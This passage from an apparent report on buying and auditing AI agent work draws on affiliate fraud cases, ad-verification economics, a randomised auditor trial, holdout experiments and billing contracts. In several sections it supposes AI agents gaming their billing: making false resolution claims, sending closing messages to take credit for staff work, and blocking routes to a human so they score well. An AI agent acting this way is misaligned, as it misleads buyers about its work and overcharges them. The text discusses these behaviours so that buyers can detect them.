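DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions measured. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) gives DoubleVerify's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $205.6 million. About 91% came from advertisers, and the rest came from platforms and publishers that paid to have their own ad space checked.

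If the fee is the same for valid and invalid impressions, the verifier gains nothing directly by passing a bot as human. But it earns less if an advertiser responds to bad results by buying fewer ads. A competitor, FouAnalytics, offers unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year, so its fee doesn't depend on how many ads the advertiser buys.

Advertisers have few large verifiers to choose from. DoubleVerify and IAS receive roughly three quarters of verification spending, according to an estimate in *HUMAN needs one or two clients to prove its ad suite* (Rijo, 2026). The audience measurement company Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify in November 2026, as reported in *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition* (Manfredi, 2026).

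### Who policed affiliates best

Edelman and Brandi examined whether it matters who checks affiliates for misconduct. A merchant can have its own staff police its affiliates, hire a specialist firm, or leave the job to the affiliate network that tracks the sales. In February and March 2012, the researchers ran software that browsed the web as an ordinary user would and looked for misconduct against 4,523 merchants. In more than 2 million page loads, it recorded misconduct 18,264 times, affecting 2,446 of the merchants.

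The researchers looked for four practices. People in the industry generally regard two of them as clear violations: cookie stuffing, the trick used against eBay, and adware, which detects when someone visits a shop and reroutes the visit through an affiliate's link. Opinions differ on the other two, typosquatting and loyalty software. Typosquatters register misspellings of a shop's web address and collect a commission for sending visitors on to the right one. Loyalty software inserts an affiliate link automatically, supposedly in exchange for rebates. Typosquatting made up about 80% of the observations.

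The table compares programmes run by networks and by specialists with those run by the merchant's own staff, after adjusting for the merchant's popularity, type of website, network and commission payments. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Misconduct | Run by a network | Run by a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Adware (clear) | 31% less* | 12% more |
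| Cookie stuffing (clear) | 24% less | 44% less* |
| Typosquatting (borderline) | 40% more* | 17% more |
| Loyalty software (borderline) | 1% less | 1% more |
| All four | 28% more* | 13% more |

These percentages treat the published coefficients as logarithms, as is usual for this type of regression. The paper presents the coefficients as numbers of extra observations, but that would mean specialists prevented 0.57 cases of cookie stuffing per merchant when the average was only 0.08.

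According to the paper's abstract, specialists are best at excluding clear violators and in-house staff are best at excluding borderline ones, but the results only partly support this. Specialists did best on cookie stuffing, but networks did best on adware, and specialists did not differ significantly from in-house staff when the researchers combined the two violations. Specialists did worse than in-house staff on borderline practices, but not significantly. The firmest finding is that merchants that had networks run their programmes suffered about 38% more borderline misconduct than those that used their own staff.

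Edelman and Brandi attribute the pattern to differences in information and pay. A network sees what each affiliate does across all its merchants, a specialist sees several merchants, and in-house staff see only what the network shares with them. But those with more information have less incentive to stop fraud. In the paper's example, the network and the specialist each charge 20% of commissions for managing the programme, and the network charges another 30% for tracking sales. If a dishonest affiliate costs the merchant an extra dollar in commission, the network earns 50 cents and the specialist earns 20 cents. A network that expels the affiliate may also have to expel it from every other merchant's programme.

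A network still has a reason to stop clear violations, since a merchant that discovers one may leave. eBay ended a seven-year relationship with its network, Commission Junction, after discovering major affiliate fraud. But merchants rarely leave over borderline practices. Some in-house staff also have a conflict of interest, because they receive a bonus when the affiliate programme grows.

The study has some weaknesses. The researchers used each programme's contact address to infer who ran it, and could not tell for 38% of merchants. They also estimate that their software found at most a tenth of all misconduct. Merchants chose their own arrangements, so other differences between merchants might explain some of the results, although the researchers found little sign that merchants chose with fraud in mind.

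### Changing who pays the auditor

A randomised trial with pollution auditors avoids that last problem. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative, run with the regulator at 233 plants chosen at random from 473. For two years, these plants were randomly assigned auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

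Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

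The trial changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also concerned a physical quantity that a second person could measure again, whereas two reviewers who read the same support conversation may honestly disagree. Still, the trial is strong evidence against letting a vendor choose and pay the firm that certifies its claims.

Letting the buyer choose and pay the verifier creates the opposite risk, because the buyer saves money when the verifier rejects good work. If a lot of money depends on the result, the two sides can agree on a list of firms, pick one at random and split a fixed fee.

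### Four possible verifiers of agent work

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Incentive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own evaluator | The agent's full logs | Knows how its agent tends to fail | The vendor earns more when claims pass | None from the vendor |
| The buyer's staff | The buyer's records and customers; the vendor's logs only if it shares them | Know the business, but perhaps not how agents fail | The buyer saves money when claims fail | None from the buyer |
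| An outside firm | Whatever the two sides provide | Can learn from several clients | Depends on its fee and on who can replace it | Good if neither side controls the fee |
| A second AI model | Whatever its operator provides | Can read every claim, but may trust confident wording | That of its operator | No more than its operator has |

Like the affiliate network, the vendor has the best information and the worst incentive. The network in Edelman and Brandi's example earned 50 cents on each wasted dollar, while a vendor that bills for a false claim collects the whole dollar. The vendor's evaluator can still be useful for removing doubtful claims before billing, which is how Zendesk uses a language model. But the buyer should treat a claim that passes the vendor's check as unverified.

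The buyer's staff are well suited to judging borderline cases, such as when a customer got a correct answer but had to ask three times. They know what the buyer wanted, and outsiders have no strong reason to protect the buyer's interests when the contract doesn't settle a case. The buyer should not give the job to the manager who bought the agent, because that manager may want the project to look successful.

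An outside firm is most useful when it has seen the same agent fail elsewhere. The buyer should give the firm explicit rules, as Edelman and Brandi advise merchants that outsource. A small buyer may not be able to afford an outside firm. If each review costs $3, an audit of 300 claims costs $900, or 9% of a monthly bill of $9,900. Auditing once a quarter would cost 3% of the quarter's bills.

Whoever operates a second AI model chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what counts as a failure, so the model is not a separate party. It can also share weaknesses with the first check. If two detectors each miss 13% of false statements, as FaithDetector did, and their errors are unrelated, a false statement gets past both 1.7% of the time. But if both miss the same statements, the second detector catches none of the false statements the first one missed. A model from a different developer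 may help, but the buyer should measure how often the two checks make the same mistake.

Most buyers could combine these verifiers. Their own staff can decide borderline cases, and someone independent of the vendor can audit the random sample that determines refunds.

### Paying a verifier to be accurate

Extrapolation makes it more important how a verifier is paid. If each rejected claim takes $33 off the bill, as in the earlier audit of 300 claims, a verifier that earns 3% of the approved amount loses about $1 per rejection. One that earns 25% of the refunds gains $8.25, whether or not the rejection was right.

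A flat fee per review removes both incentives but creates a third, to approve claims without reading them. If a proper review costs the verifier $3 in staff time, each unread approval saves it $3. The buyer could recheck 10% of the verifier's decisions, but if only 5% of claims are false, an unread approval has a 0.5% chance of being both wrong and rechecked. The penalty for each error caught would then have to exceed $600 to make skipping reviews unprofitable.

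Planted false claims work much better, because the buyer already knows they are false. If one in ten claims in the sample is planted, a penalty of $30 for each one missed is enough. Even careful verifiers make mistakes, and if they miss 10% of the planted claims, the penalty has to rise to about $33. The buyer should then add about 33 cents to the fee for each review to cover the penalties a careful verifier can expect. The sample also needs planted true claims, with a penalty for rejecting them, or the verifier could reject everything.

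### Testing a verifier with known false claims

Before hiring a verifier, the buyer can test each candidate on the same set of claims with known answers. The set should include fabrications, overclaiming and failures billed under a generous reading of the contract, and the buyer should score each kind separately. If a candidate misses the fabrications because it sees only the vendor's logs, the buyer should share its own payment records.

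A small difference in how many false claims two candidates catch is weak evidence that one is better. If one firm catches 90 of 100 false claims and another catches 80, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

After hiring, the buyer should mix test claims into the ordinary work and make them hard to recognise. eBay's dishonest affiliates knew how investigators worked. According to Edelman and Brandi, Hogan and Dunning allegedly avoided planting cookies on computers in areas where they thought eBay and Commission Junction had staff. Hogan also admitted to planting only one cookie per IP address, so an investigator who repeated a test from the same address would have found nothing. Dunning told the FBI that an account manager at Commission Junction had supplied inside information for a 10% fee, but there are no further details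 in the court records. As few people as possible should know which claims are tests, and test customers should not all use new accounts or the buyer's office network.

The buyer can test the vendor's evaluator by having testers pose as customers. A tester might ask for something the agent cannot do, receive a useless answer and leave without complaint. If the buyer pays only for solved problems, the vendor should not bill for that conversation. The contract should permit such tests, and the buyer should tell the vendor about them afterwards so it can correct its records.

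Each test should continue until payment is settled. Suppose the buyer plants 100 false claims. The verifier flags 90 and removes 85 from its count, but the vendor's billing system credits the buyer for only 70. The verifier can truthfully report a 90% detection rate, while the buyer still pays for 30 false claims. The buyer should use 70% when working out whether false claims are profitable, because the vendor still gets paid for any flagged claim that stays on the invoice.

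The buyer should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes its agent or the verifier changes its model. If the new agent makes more convincing false claims, a verifier that caught 90% of the old agent's false claims may catch far fewer of the new ones.

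## Measuring what the agent caused

A verifier can confirm that an agent did everything the contract requires without knowing whether the buyer is better off. For example, a customer who would have quickly found the answer on the help page may ask the agent instead, and the vendor then bills for a real resolution. An incremental result is one that would not have happened without the paid party's work. To count incremental results, a buyer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, because logs don't record that.

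### How last-click attribution pays the wrong party

Attribution is the rule that decides which party gets credit, and payment, for an event. Most affiliate programmes use last-click attribution. When a shopper follows an affiliate's link, the merchant's website stores that affiliate's ID in a cookie, and a later click on another affiliate's link replaces it. At checkout, the merchant pays the affiliate whose ID is in the cookie. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the rule as all-or-nothing. If a shopper spends an hour reading a reviewer's laptop comparison, follows the reviewer's link, and then clicks a coupon site's link just before paying, the coupon site gets the whole commission.

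The last-click rule is simple to apply, but the easiest way to get the last click is to find people who have already decided to buy. Edelman and Brandi observe that affiliate fraud usually targets such people.

Shawn Hogan did this to eBay on a huge scale with hidden cookies. eBay paid an affiliate up to 75% of its revenue from a referred user's purchases within seven days, or about 12% of each item's price. It also paid up to $35 for a new user who registered and placed a bid within 30 days. If one in 200 people who received a cookie spent $50 on eBay that week anyway, a million cookies would have earned about $30,000 in commission without causing any sales.

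The indictment alleged that the users who earned Hogan more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007 would have come to eBay anyway. He pleaded guilty in December 2012, and in May 2014 a judge imposed five months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Edelman and Brandi also report three months' probation, but Small Business Trends (2014) reports three years. Hogan wrote on a forum that a plea deal was cheaper than a trial, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*. Hogan and Brian Dunning, eBay's second-largest affiliate, reportedly claimed that eBay had known about the cookies, but they could not prove it.

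Dunning's case suggests how hard it is to establish what share of sales an affiliate did not cause. eBay paid Dunning's company about $5.2 million over roughly a year, but the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen Month Prison Term Defrauding eBay* puts the fraudulent commissions at $200,000 to $400,000, or 4% to 8% of the total. The two sides agreed on that range for sentencing, so it may reflect what prosecutors could prove more than how many of the sales Dunning's company caused.

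### The dispute over Honey

Hogan's cookies went to people who had asked for nothing. Honey, a browser extension that PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020, is a harder case because shoppers install it to save money. When a shopper reaches a participating merchant's checkout, Honey offers to look for coupons, and PayPal can earn a commission on the sale.

Online creators who earn money from affiliate links sued PayPal in December 2024 over its browser extension, Honey. They allege that when a shopper interacts with Honey's pop-up, the extension briefly loads a hidden tab that replaces the creator's ID with Honey's. According to their complaint, until at least December 2024 this happened even if Honey found no coupons and the shopper just closed the pop-up.

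Affiliate networks have "stand-down" rules that require extensions to leave an existing referral alone. The creators allege that Honey obeyed these rules mainly when it suspected that the user was a tester. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) lists the signals Honey allegedly used to spot testers, including the account's age and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's website. The YouTube channel MegaLag, which published the first investigation of Honey, also reported that Honey harmed merchants by collecting private discount codes at checkout, including codes meant for employees and veterans, and leaking them.

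PayPal's lawyers called its practices legal and responsible. In January 2026 a spokesperson said that the code behind the stand-down problem predated PayPal's purchase of Honey, appeared to affect less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic, and was no longer active. MegaLag disputes the percentage because PayPal could change which users the code affected without updating the extension. Three affiliate networks penalised Honey that month, but one, Rakuten, had readmitted it by May.

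Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' complaint in November 2025, partly because it did not show that their contracts entitled them to the lost commissions. The creators refiled with contract terms and two test purchases. Their expert followed a creator's link to Dell and bought something without Honey, and the creator received a commission. When the expert repeated the purchase with Honey, the creator received nothing.

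On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed every claim to proceed. PayPal had argued that many sales would never have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. The judge replied that this might well be true but would at most affect the amount of damages. The ruling does not establish that PayPal did anything wrong. The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* (2025), since updated, gives a tentative trial date in late 2027 and notes that Capital One settled a similar suit by creators without admitting liability. A judge dismissed a separate suit by British users of Honey in June 2026, and MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they have appealed.

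The test purchases are good evidence about who got the credit, but they can't show who caused an ordinary sale, because the expert intended to buy both times. A creator's viewer might also have bought the same laptop without watching the video. To find out what Honey adds, somebody would have to hide its pop-up from randomly chosen shoppers and compare their spending with that of shoppers who could still see it.

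The swap itself may matter little to merchants, who pay one commission either way. They lose more when no affiliate sent the shopper and Honey collects a commission on a sale they would have made anyway. In 2025 Google barred extensions in its Chrome store from claiming commissions without giving users a benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey responded by switching on cashback at nearly all its partner stores, mostly at rates of 0.1% to 1%. A rebate of 10 cents on a $100 order may satisfy Google's rule, but it will rarely persuade anyone to buy.

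### What happened when eBay stopped its search ads

eBay did run experiments to find out what its own search ads caused. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), the researchers separate ads on brand keywords, which are searches that include eBay's name, from ads on other searches, such as "used guitar".

When eBay suspended its brand ads, most of the people who would have clicked them clicked the free search result for eBay instead. The brand ads had no measurable short-term benefit. People who type a company's name into a search engine are usually already trying to reach its website.

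The other ads took more work to test, because somebody who searches for a used guitar may never think of eBay. As Gordon and colleagues describe, eBay stopped its Google ads in a sample of cities and kept them running elsewhere to compare sales between the two. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers. But eBay spent most of the money on ads for frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change, and the average return was negative.

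eBay had previously believed that search ads were effective at generating incremental sales. The experiments put the returns at a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Those methods had relied on a relationship between clicks and sales that exists even when ads do nothing, because people who are about to buy something search for it and click on what they find. Uber's campaign pause pointed the same way, but without a random comparison group.

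Results vary between companies. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) summarises a similar test at the car website Edmunds.com, which recovered less than half of its paid search traffic through free results. Edmunds ranks lower than eBay in free search results, so its ads could bring in more visitors who would not otherwise have come. A buyer of agent work should also be careful with another company's results, because an agent will probably add less at a company whose help pages already answer most questions.

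### How large an experiment has to be

Even a well-designed experiment can fail to give a useful answer. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and financial companies, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. A profitable ad needs to change very few purchases, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the enormous variation in people's spending.

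They work through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. The average person spent $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. To test for an effect, a researcher compares average sales in a group that saw the ads with those in an equally large group that did not. The expected test statistic is

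*t* = √(*N*/2) × *d*/*s*

where *N* is the number of people in each group, *d* is the true difference in average sales and *s* is the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, *t* is 3.3 and the test would detect the effect about 95% of the time. With 100,000 in each group, *t* is only 1.04, and the test would miss this healthy return 74% of the time.

Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the most powerful one would have needed to be seven times larger to do so.

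Comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who did not is cheaper but much less accurate. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, showing someone an ad costs half a cent and each extra customer brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it wins over one person in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. The president of the measurement company comScore recommended this comparison in 2008, calling it "straightforward", and used it to report a 300% improvement.

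Agents that handle support requests are easier to measure than ads, because each one can change the result for a large share of customers. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contact ended without staff, the number of customers needed in each group to reach a *t* of 3 is

*N* = 9 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)]/(*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the rates with and without the agent. At a *t* of 3, the test detects a real effect about nine times out of ten.

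| Measured result | With the agent | Without it | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support contact ends without staff | 67% | 40% | 57 |
| Support contact ends without staff | 67% | 64% | about 4,500 |
| Prospect buys | 2.2% | 2.0% | about 92,500 |

A mid-sized company could test a support agent within weeks, but many companies will never have enough prospects to test a sales agent that raises purchases by 10%. These numbers are only enough to detect that the agent has an effect, so a buyer that wants to know how much it is paying for each incremental result needs a larger test.

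### How agents get credit for other people's work

Many customers who ask an agent for help could have found the answer themselves, and this is the most common source of unearned credit for agents. Some problems also go away without help, as when a late parcel arrives while the customer waits.

An agent can also get credit for the work of the buyer's staff. Suppose an employee spends 40 minutes finding out why a payment failed and fixes the fault, and the agent then tells the customer and closes the ticket. A billing system based only on who closed the ticket will credit the agent. This is equivalent to last-click attribution in advertising, and a vendor could exploit it by having its agent send a closing message whenever staff have nearly finished.

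The selection of cases can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, solves 90% of the 600 simple ones, and passes the 400 hard ones to the buyer's employees, who solve 70%. The vendor can truthfully report that its agent has a higher success rate than the employees, but the employees might have solved 95% of the simple requests. Comparing the two rates repeats the comScore mistake, because the two groups of requests differed before anyone worked on them.

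An agent is often right to pass on hard cases, but it is a mistake to value each simple case at the cost of an average one.

### Designing a holdout

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of cases in which the buyer doesn't use the agent. The buyer uses the agent as usual in the rest. Because the cases are split at random, a large difference in results between the two groups is probably due to the agent.

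The buyer should usually randomise by customer instead of by conversation. If a customer gets the agent on Monday and an employee on Tuesday about the same fault, nobody can tell which solved it. The buyer's own system should make the assignment before anyone reads the request, and each customer should stay in the same group until the test ends. If several people at a company share an account, they should all go into the same group.

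The comparison must include everyone in both groups, even customers who immediately asked for a human or whose requests the agent refused. If the buyer leaves those customers out, only the cases that suited the agent remain, and the agent will look better than it is.

A small holdout measures the effect of withholding the agent from a few customers, which may differ from the effect of cancelling the contract. The agent still handles most requests during the test, so customers in the holdout face a shorter queue for staff than they would if the agent did not exist, and fewer of them give up. A buyer with many separate teams or regions can switch the agent off entirely for some of them, as eBay did with its ads in some cities. But customers in one region share its staff and its problems, so 1,000 customers in two regions provide much less information than 1,000 randomised individually.

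#### Measuring the same thing in both groups

The buyer can't use the vendor's "resolved" label as the measured result, because customers in the holdout never receive that label. The buyer needs records that cover both groups, such as staff minutes spent on each customer and whether the customer came back about the same problem within two weeks. The buyer can also send both groups the same short survey after the same delay.

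It is easy to record whether a contact ended without involving staff, but this measure also counts customers who gave up. An agent that makes it hard to reach a human will therefore score well. The buyer should also check whether the problem was solved, at least for a random sample from each group.

#### Choosing the share to withhold

Withholding the agent from more customers makes the estimate more precise but sends more work to staff. The table assumes 10,000 customers with one request each, of whom 67% finish without staff if they get the agent and 40% if they do not.

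| Share withheld | Margin of error on the 27-point difference | Extra requests for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 points | 135 |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 270 |
| 20% | 2.4 points | 540 |
| 50% | 1.9 points | 1,350 |

Raising the share from 10% to 50% creates five times as much extra work but reduces the margin of error by less than half, so 10% is a sensible choice here. If staff cost $6 per request, the 270 extra requests cost $1,620, but the buyer avoids about $663 in vendor fees at $0.99 per resolution, so the test's net cost is about $957. A buyer with 500 requests a month would need to use a larger share or run the test for several months.

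The test should run for whole weeks, since weekend requests may be different, and should cover any predictable peak, such as the days after an invoice goes out. The buyer should fix the end date in advance, because checking daily and stopping when the results look good makes it more likely to mistake random variation for a real effect. The vendor may replace the model behind its agent after the test. Keeping a permanent holdout of a few per cent will reveal a large change, though slowly.

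#### Withholding help fairly

Customers in the holdout must still get help. They should get whatever support the company offered before it had an agent, normally from its staff, and should not wait longer than other customers who need staff. The buyer should exclude urgent requests, such as a stolen card or a question about a medicine, before randomising customers.

Testing is harder at night because, if no staff are working, withholding the agent could leave a customer without help until morning. The buyer can limit the test to hours when staff are available, but the result will not apply to nights, when the agent may add most. A company that has not yet given its agent to every customer can instead choose at random who gets it first. The customers still waiting serve as the holdout, and nobody loses a service they already had.

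Withholding an agent from some customers is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. If early results show that customers without the agent are clearly worse off, the buyer should end the test or reduce the holdout to the smallest useful size. If customers with the agent are worse off, the buyer should switch it off.

### What an incremental resolution costs

Suppose that 67% of contacts end without staff when the agent is on, and assume that 40% would do so when it is off. The vendor charges $0.99 for every contact that ends without staff. Out of 1,000 contacts, the vendor bills for 670 and the buyer pays $663. But 400 would have ended without staff anyway, so the agent accounts for 270. Each incremental resolution costs

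$0.99 × 670/270 = $2.46

The 40% is an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it. The cost would be $1.41 at 20% and $9.48 at 60%. With the 10% holdout described above, the margin of error is 3.2 points, so the cost would range from about $2.20 to $2.79, which is precise enough for most decisions.

Suppose a survey then shows that some of these customers had given up. The problem was solved without staff in 57% of all contacts with the agent on and 35% with it off. The agent now accounts for 220 solved problems per 1,000 contacts, at $3.02 each.

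Whether $2.46 is a good price depends on how much staff time the agent saves. At $36 an hour, a ten-minute contact costs $6 in staff time, so preventing one saves the buyer much more than the agent's price. But if the agent mostly prevents four-minute contacts, each saves only $2.40, slightly less than the price. A buyer that records staff minutes in both groups can measure the saving directly, without guessing which contacts the agent prevented.

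### When several agents claim one result

Last-click attribution limits a merchant to one commission per sale if one system records every click. Merchants that join two affiliate networks may be billed twice for the same sale, because each network records only its own clicks. A series of posts that includes *Reactivation Violations by Wildfire Shopping Extensions* (Edelman, 2026) identifies 527 merchants that may have this problem because they use ShopMy, a platform for creators, alongside another network. ShopMy advised merchants to look for duplicates and cancel the commission on the other network, even if that network had the last click.

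Companies that use several AI agents can have the same problem. One vendor's agent may identify the customer and the order, a second vendor's agent may issue the refund, and both vendors may bill for a resolution. A limit of one charge per issue therefore has to cover all the vendors together. Since neither vendor can see the other's records, the buyer needs to agree with them in advance on who gets paid. Paying whichever agent acted last encourages agents to compete to send the closing message. A fixed fee for each agreed step is usually simpler.

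A holdout can measure what each agent adds, but there may be no single right way to divide the credit. Suppose a buyer randomly assigns customers to four groups and finds the following.

| Agents available | Contacts that end without staff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Agent A only | 55% |
| Agent B only | 60% |
| Both | 67% |

Agent A adds 15 points on its own but only 7 if the buyer already has agent B. Agent B adds 20 points on its own but only 12 if the buyer already has agent A. If each vendor claims what its agent adds on its own, the claims total 35 points, although the two agents together add only 27. One solution is to average each agent's two figures, which gives 11 points to A and 16 to B, for a total of 27. Economists call this division the Shapley value.

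The average is a reasonable way to split a bonus, but it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to keep an agent. If the buyer cancels agent A, the share of contacts that end without staff falls by 7 points. If each vendor charges $0.99 for every contact that ends without staff, agent A costs $663 per 1,000 contacts and prevents 70 staff contacts that agent B alone would not, at $9.48 each. The buyer should probably drop agent A or negotiate a much lower price.

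### Whether causation should set the price

When a holdout shows that 400 of 670 resolutions would have happened anyway, those 400 are not false claims. The buyer sent the customers to the agent, the agent helped them, and the buyer had agreed to pay for that, so the vendor can fairly expect the money. Hogan's position was different because the hidden cookies did nothing for eBay or its customers, and eBay had not knowingly agreed to buy them.

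Paying only for incremental results would also make the vendor's income depend on things it does not control. If the buyer improves its help pages and the share of contacts that end without staff when the agent is off rises from 40% to 50%, the agent's contribution could fall from 27 points to 17. The vendor would lose 37% of its income for the same work. The buyer would also run the test that determines its own bill, and would pay less when more of the holdout contacts ended without staff. Even if the buyer ran the test honestly, the margin of error in the 10% holdout would let the bill for 1,000 contacts vary from about $585 to $742, at $2.46 per incremental resolution.

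For ordinary support work, it therefore makes more sense to pay for each resolution that meets the contract and to use the holdout when deciding whether to renew. The buyer can convert the result into a maximum price. If each incremental resolution saves $2.40 in staff time, the buyer breaks even at

$2.40 × 270/670 = $0.97 per billed resolution

At $0.99 it is paying slightly too much, unless it also values faster answers or help at night. It can use that figure in the negotiation.

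When a buyer is paying to change what people do, the price should depend on how much change the agent caused, especially if the vendor can choose whom to approach. Suppose a vendor's agent tries to keep subscribers who have started to cancel, and the vendor charges $20 for each one who stays. Out of every 1,000, 300 stay with the agent and 250 would have stayed without it. The buyer pays $6,000 to keep 50 extra subscribers, or $120 each. If a subscriber is worth $100 in future profit, the buyer loses money even though every claim is true, and the vendor could increase its fees by concentrating on people who were likely to stay anyway. A comparison with about 1,400 subscribers in each group, with and without the agent, is enough to detect this difference, so a large subscription company could pay for the measured increase instead. At $60 for each extra subscriber, the vendor would earn $3,000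 per 1,000 subscribers who started to cancel, and could earn more from them only by retaining more people who would otherwise have left.

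## Contract terms, disputes and a complete example

A buyer who proves that a claim is false can still lose the money if the contract gives no right to a refund. Search engines have refunded some invalid clicks for at least twenty years, but they decide which ones, and advertisers have had trouble checking those decisions.

### How Google repays advertisers

According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, Google removes invalid clicks from the advertiser's bill if it finds them before the end of the month. If it finds more after billing, it credits the advertiser "when appropriate and possible". An advertiser that suspects Google has missed some can request an investigation of the past 60 days and submit its server logs as evidence. Google reports any resulting credit but won't confirm whether it counted a particular click as valid.

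Google has gradually made the credits easier to see. Bills labelled them "Service Adjustments" until Google's *Invalid click credits* (2006) announced the clearer label "Adjustment - Click Quality". Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* describes a newer report that breaks the credits down by campaign and recalculates what each campaign cost. PPC Land's *Google Ads documents Invalid Activity Credit Report for the first time* (2026) could not establish whether the report was new that spring or only its help page was.

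On November 12, 2026, Google added a summary showing how much it had saved an advertiser by filtering before billing and how much it had credited later. According to Sharma (2026), in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, businesses can see both amounts for the first time. Neither amount shows how many invalid clicks Google missed. Google tells advertisers that a rising count of filtered clicks means its defences are working, but the count could also rise because more fraudsters are attacking.

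Website owners who earn money from the ads get even less detail. Google reduces their earnings for invalid activity without telling them how much it deducted for each day or site.

### Lane's Gifts v. Google

In February 2005, a group of businesses led by the Arkansas company Lane's Gifts and Collectibles sued Google, Yahoo and other search engines over charges for invalid clicks. Google had given advertisers 60 days to report such clicks. According to Pinsent Masons' *Google close to click fraud settlement*, the proposed settlement would let advertisers report invalid clicks dating back to 2002, when Google launched its pay-per-click programme.

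A judge approved Google's click-fraud settlement in July 2006. MediaPost's *Judge Approves $90 Million Click-Fraud Settlement* reports up to $60 million in advertising credits and $30 million in lawyers' fees. The credits came to $4.50 for every $1,000 advertisers had spent, and only the lawyers received cash, according to CBS News' *Google Settles Fraud Case For $90M*. Google did not admit liability. Advertisers filed more than 70 objections, and 556 opted out. Smaller companies complained that they now had to prove their losses but lacked the resources. The judge replied that they only had to provide information to the best of their knowledge.

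The credits amounted to 0.45% of spending. Nobody could tell whether that was too little, because nobody had measured how many invalid clicks Google had charged for.

### What the Tuzhilin report found

The court also received an independent assessment of Google's filters. Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, visited Google three times, interviewed its staff and studied internal documents. In *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, he judged Google's efforts to be "reasonable".

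Advertisers could see how many invalid clicks Google had removed each day but not which ones. Tuzhilin recognized that advertisers pay for each click and have a right to know why Google considers it valid, but that fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection if Google explained its decisions. He called this conflict part of the "Fundamental Problem" of paying per click, because advertisers cannot verify or dispute a charge without knowing the rule behind it.

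Secrecy also made it hard for Google to show that it was treating advertisers fairly. Tuzhilin kept hearing complaints that Google gave no meaningful explanation of its investigations. Google had not measured its filters' error rate because its staff thought it was too difficult to collect an unbiased sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid, though Tuzhilin believed they could.

The remaining evidence was indirect. For example, complaints had risen sharply since late 2004 while refunds had hardly changed. This might have been because the filters had improved, Google had become less generous, or advertisers had become more suspicious. Tuzhilin had watched the investigators work and thought better filters were the main reason, but wrote that the evidence as a whole was not conclusive enough to satisfy a scientist.

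Some of the secrecy was probably unnecessary. Until March 2005, Google charged for both clicks when somebody double-clicked an ad. Tuzhilin considered the second click invalid and could not see why Google had taken so long to stop charging for it. Google's management had discussed the change because it would noticeably reduce revenue. Publishing the double-click rule would have helped fraudsters very little, and advertisers could have challenged it.

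Buyers of agent work could copy one of Google's policies. When Google's investigators could not decide whether clicks were valid, the company credited the advertiser for them.

### Records and deadlines

A contract for agent work should give the buyer access to the records behind each claim. Intercom already provides a list of the charged conversations, but reviewers also need the agent's log. Vendors have reasons to keep full logs private, so a reasonable compromise is for the vendor to send a few key facts with every claim and the full log only for claims in the audit sample.

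The contract also has to specify how long the vendor keeps its records. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), Intercom provides no archiving service and promises only that it will not intentionally delete customer data before the subscription ends. A buyer that discovers a problem after leaving may find the evidence gone. Tuzhilin had a similar problem at Google. Nobody on the click fraud team had worked on it in 2002, so his report's history of the early filters relies mostly on recollections. The period should not be too long either, because stored records are a privacy risk. Twelve months is reasonable for most support work, but records of disputed claims should be kept longer.

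A deadline for challenges lets the vendor close its accounts and encourages the buyer to check while the evidence is fresh. Before an update in July 2026, Google's terms for Australian advertisers gave them 60 days from the invoice date to dispute a charge, after which they waived their claim as far as the law allowed. That is too short for a buyer that audits once a quarter, because the deadline for January's invoice would pass at about the time the audit began. A limit of 120 days would suit both sides better, but it should not protect a vendor that fabricated claims or hid the evidence. The 60-day limit did not fully protect Google, since the settlement reopened more than four years of charges.

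### Getting the money back

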